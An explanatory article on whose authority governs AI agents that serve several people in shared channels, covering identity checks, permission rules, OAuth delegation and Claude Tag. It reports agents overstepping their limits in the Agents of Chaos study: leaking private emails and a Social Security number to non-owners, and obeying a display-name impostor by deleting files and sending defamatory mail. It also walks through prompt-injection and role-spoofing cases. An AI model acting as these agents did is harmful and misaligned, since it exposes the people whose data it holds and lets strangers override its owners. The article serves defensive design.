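# AI agents that serve several people: whose authority governs each action

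## What changes when an agent serves more than one person?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that can act as well as write. It reads messages, searches files, queries databases and sends email, often over several steps with little supervision. In the simplest arrangement, one person connects their own mailbox and calendar, and the agent works with that person's access. Companies now also put agents in a team's chat channels, shared workspaces and email threads, where they take requests from people with different rights to the company's data. The agent often has more access than any of these people. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), which describes one such product, contrasts "single player" with "multiplayer" use and asks whose permissions apply when more than one person is steering.

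Most of this software grew out of assistants built for one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that assistants are moving into group settings but often still handle context, identity and authority around one user, which the review calls the single-user assumption. This assumption also overlooks "non-users", people who never use the assistant but whose information enters its context or who are reached by its output. The review cannot show how often any of this causes harm, because it included only studies that traced a risk to an assistant's dealings with several people.

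### A budget channel

Imagine a company chat channel in which four people discuss a budget. Dana is the finance director, Ben an analyst, Chen an engineer, and Gia a contractor from outside the company. An agent sits in the channel with them. The company keeps payroll records, a financial forecast, a code repository and a set of meeting notes, with these rights to read them:

| | Payroll | Forecast | Code | Notes |
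|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, finance director | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ben, analyst | no | yes | no | yes |
| Chen, engineer | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gia, outside contractor | no | no | no | yes |
| The agent | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The notes are the only item all four people may read. Nobody in the channel may read everything, and even Dana has no access to the code. The agent can read everything because, to be useful to each person, it needs a connection to every system any of them works with.

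### From a message to an action

Suppose Ben asks the agent how this quarter's travel spending compares with the forecast. The chat platform delivers his message to the program that runs the agent, which is ordinary software and separate from the model. That program assembles a context, meaning all the text that the model will receive: standing instructions, Ben's message, perhaps earlier messages from the channel, stored memory, and the results of anything the agent has already looked up. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the next step as

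a ~ f( · | p, Tr, M)

where f is the model, p the user's prompt, Tr the record of actions and results so far, M the memory (in which they include the standing instructions) and a the action that comes out. The model produces that action from everything in the context at once.

A model that uses tools still outputs only text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request with the name of a tool (an operation that the developer has made available, such as a database query) and the arguments for it. The surrounding program runs the operation and adds the result to the context. The model then continues with another request or a final answer. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the code, but the model still only makes the request.

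To run the query, the program uses a credential, which is the token, key or login that proves to another system that the agent may act. The model never needs to handle the credential itself. In Claude Tag, Anthropic stores credentials separately and adds them when a request crosses the network boundary. The finance system checks the credential and returns whatever it gives access to. This exchange doesn't require the program to pass on Ben's name, and if the program leaves it out, the finance system can't apply Ben's rights. The answer then goes into the channel, where Chen and Gia can also read it.

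### The people behind one action

With a personal assistant, one person fills nearly every role in that sequence. In a channel, different people can fill those roles. Suppose Ben asks the agent to check the forecast against the notes, which Gia partly wrote. The company's IT department runs the agent, Dana supplied the login to the finance system, and Chen reads the reply.

Ben is the requester, the person whose message started the current task. Gia is a content author, someone who wrote a message, email or document that the agent reads, whether or not they are allowed to instruct it. The company, through its IT department, is the owner, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and can change or revoke its permissions. Dana holds the credential. Chen is part of the audience, everyone who can read the agent's output now or later, including someone who joins the channel next month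 and scrolls up.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses "owner" more narrowly, for the human operator who sets an agent up and controls its permissions, and "non-owner" for anyone else who deals with it. In its two-week study, both groups could reach the agents through email and the chat service Discord, and agents complied with non-owners in ways their owners had not authorised. In a company, setting up an agent and controlling it can be separate jobs. An employee who builds a shared agent and connects its tools is its creator, while the employer remains the owner. If a software vendor serves many companies from the same system or data store, each company is a tenant. The credential can belong to the requester, the creator, or the agent itself, which then has an agent identity, meaning an account of its own with its own permissions.

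A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions or rights the agent should respect. Someone can be a principal for only one of these reasons. For example, the employees whose salaries are in the payroll file give the agent no instructions, but the company presumably wants the agent to respect their privacy.

Before the agent can treat these people differently, the software around it has to distinguish between them. Attribution links a message to the person who wrote it. Authentication verifies that a claimed identity is real. Authorisation determines whether a verified person may have the agent take a given action or show them given information. A display name provides attribution at best, and Shapira and colleagues warn against taking displayed identity for verified authority. The agent's effective permissions are what it can actually do in a given task after all the rules are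 applied. Its row in the table sets the upper limit, but its effective permissions while it works for Ben could be much narrower, depending on which rule the company has chosen.

Content authors complicate this, because their words sit in the same context as the requester's, and the agent should sometimes do what they say. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe and wants it to obey the line "bake at 350°F". They contrast this with an agent that has to summarise a batch of emails, one of which contains an order to send all customer data to an outside address. "Prompt injection" commonly means text in content the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. Siu and colleagues would limit the term to commands in outside content that come from an unauthenticated source and lead to an action that does not serve the user's task, which excludes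 the recipe.

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose Ben asks the agent for everyone's salary. Siu and colleagues, who use a nearly identical example, would call the agent a confused deputy if it has permission to access payroll, Ben does not, and it runs the query anyway. This can happen even when Ben gives his real identity and doesn't know that payroll is off limits to him, because the payroll system receives a valid credential. A content author can cause the same failure without sending the agent a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, one message contains text calling for a payment, and the agent hands the job to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment goes through because the final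 system can check the credential but cannot tell that a stranger's email prompted the payment. The model itself is a doubtful safeguard because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally do not train models to question a user's authority when an instruction arrives.

### Why models assume one user

Part of the reason is the chat format. Developers mark each piece of the model's input with a role, usually system (standing instructions), user, or assistant (the model's own replies). Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that this leaves one role for all the people in the conversation. When four coworkers write in a channel, the software has to combine their messages under the user role, with a name in front of each. A format made for groups would give each person a separate role, but none of the interfaces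 that Yang and colleagues tested offered this, so they too had to write the names into the text.

A 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since revised, ranks conflicting instructions by the role of the message they appear in. System messages from OpenAI outrank messages from the developer who built the application, which outrank the user's. Dana and Gia would therefore share one level, and within a level a later instruction overrides an earlier one that it contradicts. A developer could write in a higher-ranking message that Dana alone decides about payroll, but the model would still have to infer from names in the text which messages are Dana's.

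Developers also use the user role for data other than users' messages. OpenAI defined the role as being for what end users write, but also as "a catch-all" for other data the model should receive. In Anthropic's documented procedure, the program returns tool results to the model inside a user message, though in blocks marked as results.

Training follows the same pattern, as Yang and colleagues set out in an appendix. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take prompts x, each with one good reply y, and adjust the model to make those replies more probable. They minimise

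−Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

where the sum runs over the tokens, or word pieces, of the reply. This teaches the model one best reply to one undivided context. In the next stage people compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model r(x, y) that returns a single number for the quality of a reply. They choose it to maximise

log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the reply that people preferred, y⁻ the one they rejected, and σ a function that turns the difference into a probability. The number has no label for whom the reply is better. A list of salaries is an excellent answer for Dana and a breach if Gia receives it, and a reward that stands for the average user has one score to give.

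This argument concerns how developers lay out their data, and it does not prove that a model cannot keep users apart. The prompt x can state who is speaking and who is listening. A reward model fitted to enough such prompts could score the same list high in one setting and low in another, so the limit lies more in the standard data than in the formula. The argument also has less independent support than the number of papers suggests, because Chen and colleagues describe chat formats in the same way but cite Yang and colleagues for it. Yang and colleagues also tested 26 models on their own benchmark, Muses-Bench, and found that models have some ability here without special training.

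For an agent with one principal, the problem is to choose the action a with the highest utility u(a). For several principals Yang and colleagues replace this with

maximise Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(C, Π)

Each user i has a separate utility Uᵢ, a private context Cᵢ and a level of authority pᵢ. The weight wᵢ sets how much that user's interests count, and it has to come from outside the model. C is the context the users share, and Π is an explicit policy that fixes F, the set of permitted actions. Access rights are part of the policy, not the weighted sum of utilities. If Gia may not see payroll, the agent must not show it to her, however useful that would be to her or to all four people together.

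Siu and colleagues draw on computer security, where the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it. A command to delete a file looks the same in a clean-up the user wanted and in an attack. They argue that to tell the two apart, a check needs the prompt, the task record, the memory, the state of outside systems, a list of currently authenticated sources, and a map of who may access what. Their formula for the model's input includes only the first three. The software around the model has to supply the rest, either by running the check itself or by writing the facts into the context, which works only if the model applies them.

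### One request in the budget channel

In the channel, Dana asks the agent whether the budget has room for another analyst. A good answer would use both payroll and the forecast.

When an agent serves several people, it matters who sent a request, whose access rights apply and who will read the answer. The message carries Dana's name, but once the software pastes it into the context, that name is a few characters of text among thousands. Dana and the agent are both allowed to read the forecast and the payroll file. Ben is allowed to read the forecast but not payroll, yet if he had sent the same message, the agent would still have had access to both. Dana is also allowed to know every salary behind the answer, but Ben, Chen and Gia will see the reply too, and Gia is allowed to read only the notes.

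## How does an agent know who is speaking?

Suppose a message under Dana's name asks the agent in the budget channel to post the payroll file. The agent needs to know who wrote the message (attribution), whether that is really Dana (authentication), and whether she may have the file posted where Gia can read it (authorisation). Any one of these checks can go wrong even when the other two work.

Attribution can fail without any impersonation, simply because two people share a name. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) merged ten long conversations into one memory store of 13,435 facts and tested it with 537 questions. For questions about a speaker with a shared name, 54.3% of the prompts built from the store contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. One ranking method reduced the share of lines from the wrong conversation from 37.1% to 23.7% but did not change the 54.3% figure.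 These numbers describe what the software put into the prompt, and the model may have ignored some of it. On the paper's own controlled benchmark, the corresponding figure was 12.1%, or 3.2% after a statistical correction.

If a user claims to be an assistant's developer, the assistant can correctly answer that it has no way to verify this. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) tested what four hosted assistants do when the user then invites them to check the claim by asking questions. An assistant may ask the questions, judge the answers and then treat the identity as established, although it has received no evidence from outside the chat. The paper calls this conversational false authentication. It distinguishes this error from wrongly granted authorisation, because a model can be wrong about who the user is and still be right about what that user may obtain.

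Authorisation can fail even when the agent knows who is speaking. When the agent looks up everyone's salary for Ben, who isn't allowed to see that information, better proof of his identity would not prevent the error.

### From a channel to one block of text

A chat platform records more about a message than its words, including the account that sent it, the time, and often the message it replies to. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, write a message as an author, a time and a content, and an agent's answer as

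answer = f(q, u, M)

where q is the question, u the person who asks it and M the agent's memory of the conversation. With a single user, u never changes and developers can drop it. In the channel, "How much of my budget is left?" has one answer for Ben and another for Chen, and the question alone doesn't reveal which is right.

The usual interfaces to language models have no field for the speaker, so the model can tell who is asking only from the name in front of a line, as in "Ben: travel is over forecast". The Muses-Bench team, Yang and colleagues, tried three formats for these labels: the word "says", a colon, and XML tags. The account number and the reply links reach the model only if the developer adds them.

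A label like this is easy to forge. If Gia types a line break inside her message and starts the next line with Dana's name and a colon, the model receives a line that looks exactly like one of Dana's. A developer can guard against crude forgeries like this by stripping such lines or by wrapping each message in markup that users cannot type.

The boundaries between roles already have protection of that second kind. As *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) explains, software converts all input into tokens, and a chat template adds sequences of tokens that mark where each message begins and which role it has. If outsiders could type those sequences, they could forge a user's message, much as an attacker can insert a database command through a web form. Modern templates therefore use special tokens that only the template can insert, and the software treats a typed imitation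 as ordinary text. The model often mistakes the imitation for a real marker anyway, particularly if the words after it read like a plausible user request. These tokens also separate only roles, so no special token distinguishes Dana from Gia, who are both users.

### Text that sounds like someone else

Why would a model fall for an imitation when the real marker is available to it? Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the answer inside the models. They took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in the tags of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool output, and the model's own reasoning. Then they trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the model's internal activations. The words were identical in every role, so the classifier could only learn what the tags did. For each token t it gives a probability such as

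Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

where hₜ is the model's internal state at that token.

The researchers then applied the classifier to text from 200 real conversations, on four models. When they relabelled users' text as tool output, the classifier still rated it 76–88% "user" and at most 20% "tool". Style also had a much stronger effect than the label in a separate test on a short conversation about gardening. Passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the tags attributed the whole conversation to the user.

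Simply claiming that text came from the user also worked. The team placed the same command in web pages with 212 framings. Those that stated the text came from the user were 24% of the framings but made up all of the top 5% by Userness. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent carried out the command 2% of the time where Userness was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

This is strong evidence about roles but only indirect evidence about people, because nobody in the study tried to pass for a colleague within the user role. Models probably protect names no better than roles, since names have no tags of their own, but this is an inference. The probed models also had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. *Agents of Chaos* provides some contrary evidence. An agent in that study rejected more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags and described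 them as "words in angle brackets". Ye and colleagues would attribute such refusals to memorised attack patterns, which stop helping once an attacker finds a new phrasing, and the refusals of a single agent are too little evidence to settle the matter.

### Who said what last month

Assistants also make mistakes in group conversations where no one is trying to deceive them. In the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, assistants misidentified who was speaking and who was being addressed, answered remarks that people had made to each other, and merged the beliefs of several participants.

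Memory software can also mix up what different people have said. According to Yang, Lai and colleagues, typical systems use a user's ID only to keep each person's store separate, and when two statements conflict they overwrite the older one. Suppose Ben wants the figures by quarter and Chen later asks for them by month. A store designed for one user would record Chen's request as a change of mind, and Ben would start to receive monthly figures.

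To measure such errors, the researchers had GPT-5 write about 120,000 workplace messages set in four industries, with threads, disagreements and reversed decisions. Some words meant different things to different colleagues, such as "token", which is a unit of text to a language specialist and a login credential to a systems engineer. Each question came from a particular person. The best memory system answered 46.0% of questions correctly on average. The highest score on questions about decisions that had changed was 27.1%, and the highest on terms whose meaning depended on the asker was 37.7%. BM25, an old search method that only matches words, scored 43.2% overall.

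The test is hard by design because the researchers kept only questions that a competent retrieval system had failed to answer, so the 46% does not mean that workplace agents are wrong more than half the time. The comparison with BM25 is more informative, since elaborate memory systems barely improved on a method that ignores who said what.

*SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) keeps the original messages with their sources, alongside separate summaries for each person and for the group. This design reached 71.48% accuracy on 305 questions when a large model wrote the summaries, and a small trained model came close. But it assumes reliable membership lists and correct attribution from the start, and the paper lists aliases and changes of membership as unsolved problems. The platform still has to establish who is speaking, because better memory can only preserve the identity it is given.

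### What the platform can supply

A display name is usually whatever the account holder types. Discord also gives each account a user ID that stays the same when the display name changes. A company can keep a list of its employees' IDs, and the program can look up the sender there before the model reads the message. Two people called Dana then have different entries, and a contractor who changes her display name to Dana is still matched to her own entry.

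Signatures protect a message on its way to the agent. A platform can sign each event it delivers, so that the receiving program can check that the event came from the platform and that nobody altered it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) goes further and gives every user a secret key. Each message carries a code

s = HMAC(k, [user ID, session ID, hash of the message, nonce, time])

where k is the user's key, the hash is a fingerprint of the text, and the nonce is a random number that serves only once. HMAC is a standard way to compute a code that nobody can produce without the key. A gateway outside the model rejects the message if its time falls outside a window of 300 seconds by default, if the code doesn't match, or if it has seen the nonce before. The last check stops someone from recording a real message and sending it again. The text can then claim anything it likes, including that the owner has approved,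 and the claim changes nothing about the sender's identity.

However, this design works badly in a shared channel. Each session is tied to the sender of its first verified message, and the gateway rejects any other user. For the budget channel, the program would have to open a separate session for each of the four people and give the agent some common view of the discussion. A valid code also proves only that someone with Ben's key sent the message. If Ben pastes in a paragraph by Gia, the code will still be valid, but it won't show that she wrote the paragraph.

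Verified identity can do harm if the model treats it as a reason for trust. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studied how displayed identities influence agents in coordinated tasks, using the model Minimax-M3 in several agent programs. When the researchers attested the identities, or proved them genuine, the measure of final harm rose in every program. The paper explains that attestation leaves the identity visible and makes it more credible. Hiding the identities improved results in 20 of 24 combinations of program and measure. A company can't hide identities from the software that decides who may read payroll, but it can keep that decision in the software so that the model doesn't treat "verified: Dana" as a sign that everything in the message is safe.

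### Verified senders, unverified words

Email has its own sender checks, but they verify only the domain a message comes from. Under the SPF standard, a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending domain adds a cryptographic signature to the message. DMARC checks that a domain confirmed by either method matches the domain in the visible "From" line. A message that passes for the domain of Dana's employer may still not have been written by Dana, and an outsider who registers a similar-looking domain can pass all three checks for that domain.

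Forwarded mail is harder to verify. If Ben forwards a thread in which Dana appears to approve a payment, the checks apply only to Ben's message. He could have edited or invented Dana's words before sending it. A signature over the whole body shows that the text hasn't changed since Ben's mail server signed it, but it wouldn't reveal changes he made before then. To rely on the approval, the agent would need to get Dana's original message from her own mailbox or ask her.

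The speaker labels in meeting transcripts are often guesses made by software. *M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can answer questions about particular speakers and match utterances to the people who said them. Its more than 12,000 items pair audio with transcripts and are drawn from four collections of recorded conversation. The models generally captured what people said but often failed to identify who said it.

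*HEAR Who Said What* (2026) offers a reason. When the context suggested a likely speaker, leading speech models relied on the meaning of the words and ignored the voice. If that carries over to meetings, a sentence that sounds like a finance director's would tend to end up under the finance director's name, even if Ben said it, and an agent that later reads the notes has no recording to check them against. A model trained in the same study to attend to voices did better, so training can reduce the weakness. Both papers used research benchmarks, and a commercial service may do better, especially where each participant joins from a separate account and microphone.

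### Two weeks with live agents

*Agents of Chaos* shows these failures in a running system. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents on two Discord servers using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. The agents had email accounts and ran around the clock, each on its own virtual machine, where it could execute commands. Each could also rewrite its own standing instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, both current models in February 2026. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break the agents. The paper describes eleven cases of failure and five attempts that didn't go as planned.

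Many of the failures happened without anyone using a false identity. The agents listed directories, created and transferred files, and ran commands for people other than their owners, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about lost emails, accused it of a breach of privacy, and said time was running out. Ash gave him a table of 124 email records, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine emails.

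In another case, the team planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in the mailbox of an invented owner. The agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when a non-owner asked for the text and a summary of each email, it handed over everything, including the number. One of the emails was a short reply acknowledging a request about a shoe return, and Jarvis added the owner's details from earlier in the thread as context.

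The clearest failure of authentication also involved Ash. A researcher whom Ash had already refused changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, and there Ash accepted "Chris" as its owner. Ash complied with a system shutdown, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and let the impostor change its name and reassign administrative access.

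Discord had assigned the impostor the same ID in both channels. In the old channel, Ash had a record of that ID under another name and could spot the mismatch. In the new one, it had no earlier messages and no warning, so it relied on the display name and the tone. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that it can check a speaker's ID against it in every channel. They call this a partial remedy, since it depends on Discord and gets harder when an agent works across several services. After the two weeks, a researcher used the same impersonation to have Ash send defamatory claims about a named person to its entire mailing list.

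But a permanent ID identifies an account, which someone can steal. To test this, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, from his own address, claimed to be their owner, and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly refused to believe him. They then asked the Discord account for confirmation and accepted its answer, "I am still me, your creator", as proof, although a thief would have answered the same way. A sounder check would have used a channel that the supposed thief didn't control, but the agents had none and didn't look for one.

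One agent also failed to recognize its own earlier messages in a shared channel. It thought a second copy of itself had written them and began posting its source code so that the two could compare.

Shapira and colleagues trace much of this to the lack of a stakeholder model, a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, who else it deals with, and what it owes to each. Without one, they argue, agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, most recently or most coercively. They also argue that a model cannot reliably authenticate instructions, because instructions and data reach it as the same kind of tokens. They distinguish fundamental limits like this from faults that better engineering could repair, but admit that the distinction isn't always clear. The impersonation of Chris seems to involve both. Ordinary software can easily compare two ID numbers, but when the comparison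 is left to the model, the result depends on what is in its context.

The study aimed to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist under realistic conditions, and a single example is enough for that. It did not estimate failure rates, and nobody can work them out afterwards, because several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, and the team did not document every unsuccessful attempt. The results also can't be used to rank the two models, because different people tested them on different servers with different tasks. Some of the damage reflects the set-up, which gave the agents unusually wide powers in software that was still full of bugs. The explanation of why the new channel made a difference is plausible, but it comes from one sequence with one agent. Testing it would require repeating the same request many times, with and without the earlier messages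 and the owner's ID.

### When the identity check itself is broken

Moving the identity check from the model to other software helps only if that software is sound. Large companies run IT support and other internal processes on ServiceNow's platform. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can receive messages from outside services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. The outside service first authenticates with a secret, and ServiceNow then links the sender to a ServiceNow account, so the chatbot acts with that person's permissions.

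In January 2026 the security company AppOmni described a flaw in the connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. These connections used the same secret in every customer's installation, so it would protect none of them once one outsider learned it. Anyone who presented the secret could supply an email address, and the software linked them to the matching account without asking for a second proof of identity. AppOmni wrote in its summary that an attacker needed only an email address, but according to its technical account the attacker also needed the secret.

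From there, AppOmni could direct an AI agent while posing as an administrator. In its demonstration, an agent that ServiceNow shipped to its customers created a new account and gave it full administrative rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each step, but the attacker could confirm each one under the same false identity. ServiceNow's software had already accepted the attacker as the administrator, so the attacker didn't need to trick the model about who was speaking. The permission rules worked as designed and gave the attacker the administrator's permissions.

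AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the credentials and removing the agent used in the demonstration. ServiceNow's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), confirms that an unauthenticated user could have impersonated another user and done anything that user was allowed to do. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet, but the company sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, so the claim calls for some caution. AppOmni mainly advises requiring a second factor, such as a code from an authenticator app, whenever the software links an outside user to an account. An attacker who had both the secret and an administrator's email address would then also need the administrator's phone.

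## Whose permissions should an agent use?

After the software confirms that a message came from Chen, it still has to determine which permissions apply to his request. A company can let the agent use the requester's permissions, give it permissions of its own, or allow an action only if both sets of permissions cover it.

### Three rules for the budget channel

Let P(r) be the set of things that a requester r may read, and G the set that the company has granted to the agent. The agent's effective permissions E are then one of these:

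- Requester's permissions: E = P(r)
- Agent's own permissions: E = G
- Both required: E = P(r) ∩ G

The sign ∩ means that only items in both sets remain. So far the agent in the budget channel could read everything. Suppose the company removes its access to payroll, so that G = {forecast, code, notes}. The four people keep their rights, and the rules give these results:

| | Requester's permissions | Agent's own permissions | Both required |
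|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | payroll, forecast, notes | forecast, code, notes | forecast, notes |
| Ben | forecast, notes | forecast, code, notes | forecast, notes |
| Chen | code, notes | forecast, code, notes | code, notes |
| Gia | notes | forecast, code, notes | notes |

If the agent uses its own permissions, Chen can obtain the forecast through it, although he may not open the forecast himself. Requiring both the agent and the user to have permission leaves him with only the code and notes. Under the agent's own permissions, Dana gains access to the code but loses access to payroll, so the agent can only partly answer her question about whether the budget has room for another analyst. Requiring both permissions doesn't help her, because the agent still can't open payroll.

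The company could solve Dana's problem by putting payroll back into G. But G would then include every permission, so the joint rule would give each person exactly P(r). The joint rule adds protection beyond the requester's own permissions only if G is narrow, and a narrow G makes the agent less useful to Dana.

The three rules give different results when an agent follows a planted instruction. Suppose Gia adds a line to the meeting notes telling the agent to copy out payroll, and Dana asks for a summary of the notes. With the requester's permissions, the agent can obey, because Dana may read payroll. With G as above, the other two rules prevent it. Now suppose the planted line tells the agent to copy out the forecast, and Chen requests the summary. The agent can obey with its own permissions, but not with Chen's. The joint set is never larger than either of the others, so it limits the damage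 in both cases, but it also blocks more legitimate work than they do.

Real permissions are more detailed than this table. Each one pairs an action with an object, such as "read forecast" or "edit forecast", and a person or agent may hold several overlapping grants. *Agents as first-class principals* (2026), from the software company Context, describes how the company's system works out what a person or agent may do, using the same method for both. The system combines all grants, whether direct or through a group or role, and removes anything explicitly denied. It then checks expiry dates and other policies at the moment of the action. Context offers a personal assistant, which loses access to a file when its user does, and an independent agent, which has its own grants and which several people can share. It also separates the right to use an agent from the right to change what the agent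 can reach, so Ben could ask the budget agent questions without being able to add payroll to G.

### Acting on behalf of a user

To work with Ben's permissions, the agent needs a credential that carries them. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a person give one program access to their data in another without sharing a password. The program receives a token instead. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines how a program can trade a token it already holds for one that suits a particular system and task. In this exchange, the subject is the party on whose behalf the program asks, and the actor is the party that will use the new token. When Ben asks for the forecast, he is the subject and the agent is the actor.

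The exchange could go like this:

1. The program that runs the agent holds a token that identifies Ben, obtained when he linked his account, and another that identifies the agent.
2. The program sends both to an authorisation server, which issues tokens. It names the finance system as the target and asks for a limited scope, here reading the forecast.
3. The server checks both tokens. Ben's token may contain a field called "may_act", which lists who is allowed to act for him, and the server can refuse if the agent isn't listed. The server should also authenticate the program itself, or a thief with Ben's token could trade it for others.
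4. If its policy allows the request, the server issues a new token for the finance system. One example in the standard is valid for a minute.
5. The program presents this token to the finance system, which checks it and returns the forecast.

The new token would contain fields like these, written here in simplified form:

```
sub:    Ben
act:    { sub: budget agent }
aud:    finance system
scope:  read forecast
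```

"Sub" stands for subject, "act" for actor and "aud" for audience. In OAuth, the audience is the target system, not the people who will read the answer.

This is delegation, in which the token identifies the agent and shows that it is acting for Ben, so the finance system could apply the joint rule, P(Ben) ∩ G, itself. In impersonation, the token identifies only Ben. The finance system can't distinguish the agent from him and can apply only P(Ben), so the authorisation server would have to narrow the scope beforehand. A program that submits Ben's token without one for the agent can obtain only an impersonation token. Delegation doesn't impose the joint rule, because Jones and colleagues leave the policy to each organisation.

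The exchange also happens only once, so if the company later withdraws Ben's access, a token issued earlier may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass on the withdrawal. That is a good reason to give tokens short lifetimes. As in the invoice case from the first section, a valid token doesn't show whose words prompted the action.

In a chat channel, the program first has to obtain a token for Ben. Girouard explains in *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent* that Slack can prove which account sent a message but doesn't include a credential that another system would accept for that person. Girouard works for Keycard, which sells identity software for agents. In Keycard's sample agent, each person links their Slack account to a Keycard account once, and the program then performs a token exchange for every request. In an early version, the link for connecting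 the accounts contained a Slack user ID that anyone could change. An attacker could send a colleague a link containing the attacker's own ID, and when the colleague logged in, the colleague's access would be attached to the attacker's Slack account. Keycard fixed this by signing the whole request.

This approach takes work to set up. Girouard points out that a shared agent identity needs one grant, while using the requester's permissions needs one for every pair of person and resource. In the budget channel, that means eight grants: three for Dana, two each for Ben and Chen, and one for Gia. One Keycard customer runs nearly a thousand agents that all use fixed tokens and never authenticate as the person who asked. The company didn't plan this, but its first agent worked, so it repeated the pattern.

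### Chains of agents and unfinished standards

The standard is less complete when one agent passes work to another. Jones and colleagues allow a token to list earlier actors inside the current one, so a token could show that a payments agent is acting for Ben after receiving the job from the budget agent. But the system that receives the token must base its decision only on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. If the budget agent was limited to reading, that limit carries over only if the server writes it into the new token's scope. The read-only limit in the invoice case was lost at such a handover.

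Two proposals try to fill such gaps. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications provide the parts needed to represent delegated actors, but no consistent way to do so across kinds of OAuth token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the current standard has no common rules for preserving or validating a chain of actors over several exchanges. They propose six ways to record the chain, which differ in how much of it they disclose.

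Both documents are Internet-Drafts, which are working proposals that lapse after about six months unless someone renews them. McGuinness's draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026 and the other on 17 December. A company can therefore build delegation for one user and one agent on a published standard, but if agents from several vendors hand work to each other, it would have to agree on the details with each vendor.

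### Claude Tag

Anthropic chose the agent's own permissions for shared channels in Claude Tag, its agent for Slack. It announced the product in *Introducing Claude Tag* (23 June 2026) and released it first as a beta for business customers. In a channel, Claude has its own account in each connected system. It posts in Slack as the Claude app, proposes code changes on GitHub under an app account, and queries databases through service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people.

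Administrators collect connections, code repositories and rules into what Anthropic calls an access bundle, and attach it to the whole workspace or to a channel. Channels inherit the workspace's settings unless an administrator overrides them. Each private channel has a separate identity, while public channels share one. If the legal team and the engineers have private channels, Claude can't read code from the legal channel or legal documents from the engineering channel unless an administrator has granted that access there. A connection can be read-only in a general channel but allow changes in the data team's private channel. Anthropic promises that nothing Claude learns in a private channel will appear in the wider workspace.

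Everyone in a channel shares the same access. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* presents this as an advantage, because what Claude can do there never depends on who asked. Companies can still control who may ask. According to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), they can require users to log in and have a suitable role, and Claude then treats messages from anyone else in the thread as untrusted.

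Direct messages use the requester's permissions instead. They run on that person's Claude account, with the connections that person has set up, and the work appears under their name. Dana could ask about payroll in a direct message even if the channel's agent has no access to it.

Anthropic tells administrators that they can limit each channel to what its least-privileged member may access. In the budget channel that is Gia, so G would shrink to {notes}. Nobody would gain access through the agent, but it could no longer compare Ben's travel spending with the forecast. Removing Gia from the channel wouldn't help. Ben may read the forecast but not the code, and Chen may read the code but not the forecast, so there would be no single least-privileged member. Dana, Ben and Chen would still share only {notes}. The shared set grows to {forecast, notes} only if Dana and Ben have a channel to themselves.

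A company that followed this advice strictly would tend to create many small channels whose members have similar rights. But Anthropic also reports that the teams that get the most out of Claude give it generous access from the start. Anthropic suggests starting with a few channels, reading the record of what Claude did, and adding access one grant at a time.

Anthropic plans an optional check on the requester's own permissions. Claude would then act only if both those permissions and the channel's settings allowed it (the joint rule P(r) ∩ G), so Chen could no longer obtain the forecast. Anthropic also plans temporary grants, which would let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, described the joint check as announced but not yet available, and advised companies to set permissions as if it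 didn't exist. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) contain no entry for the check up to 12 November. This is weak evidence that it hasn't been released, because the notes also omit a major September change to Claude Tag, and an entry from 5 November mentions "additional access controls" without describing them.

### Personal access inside a channel

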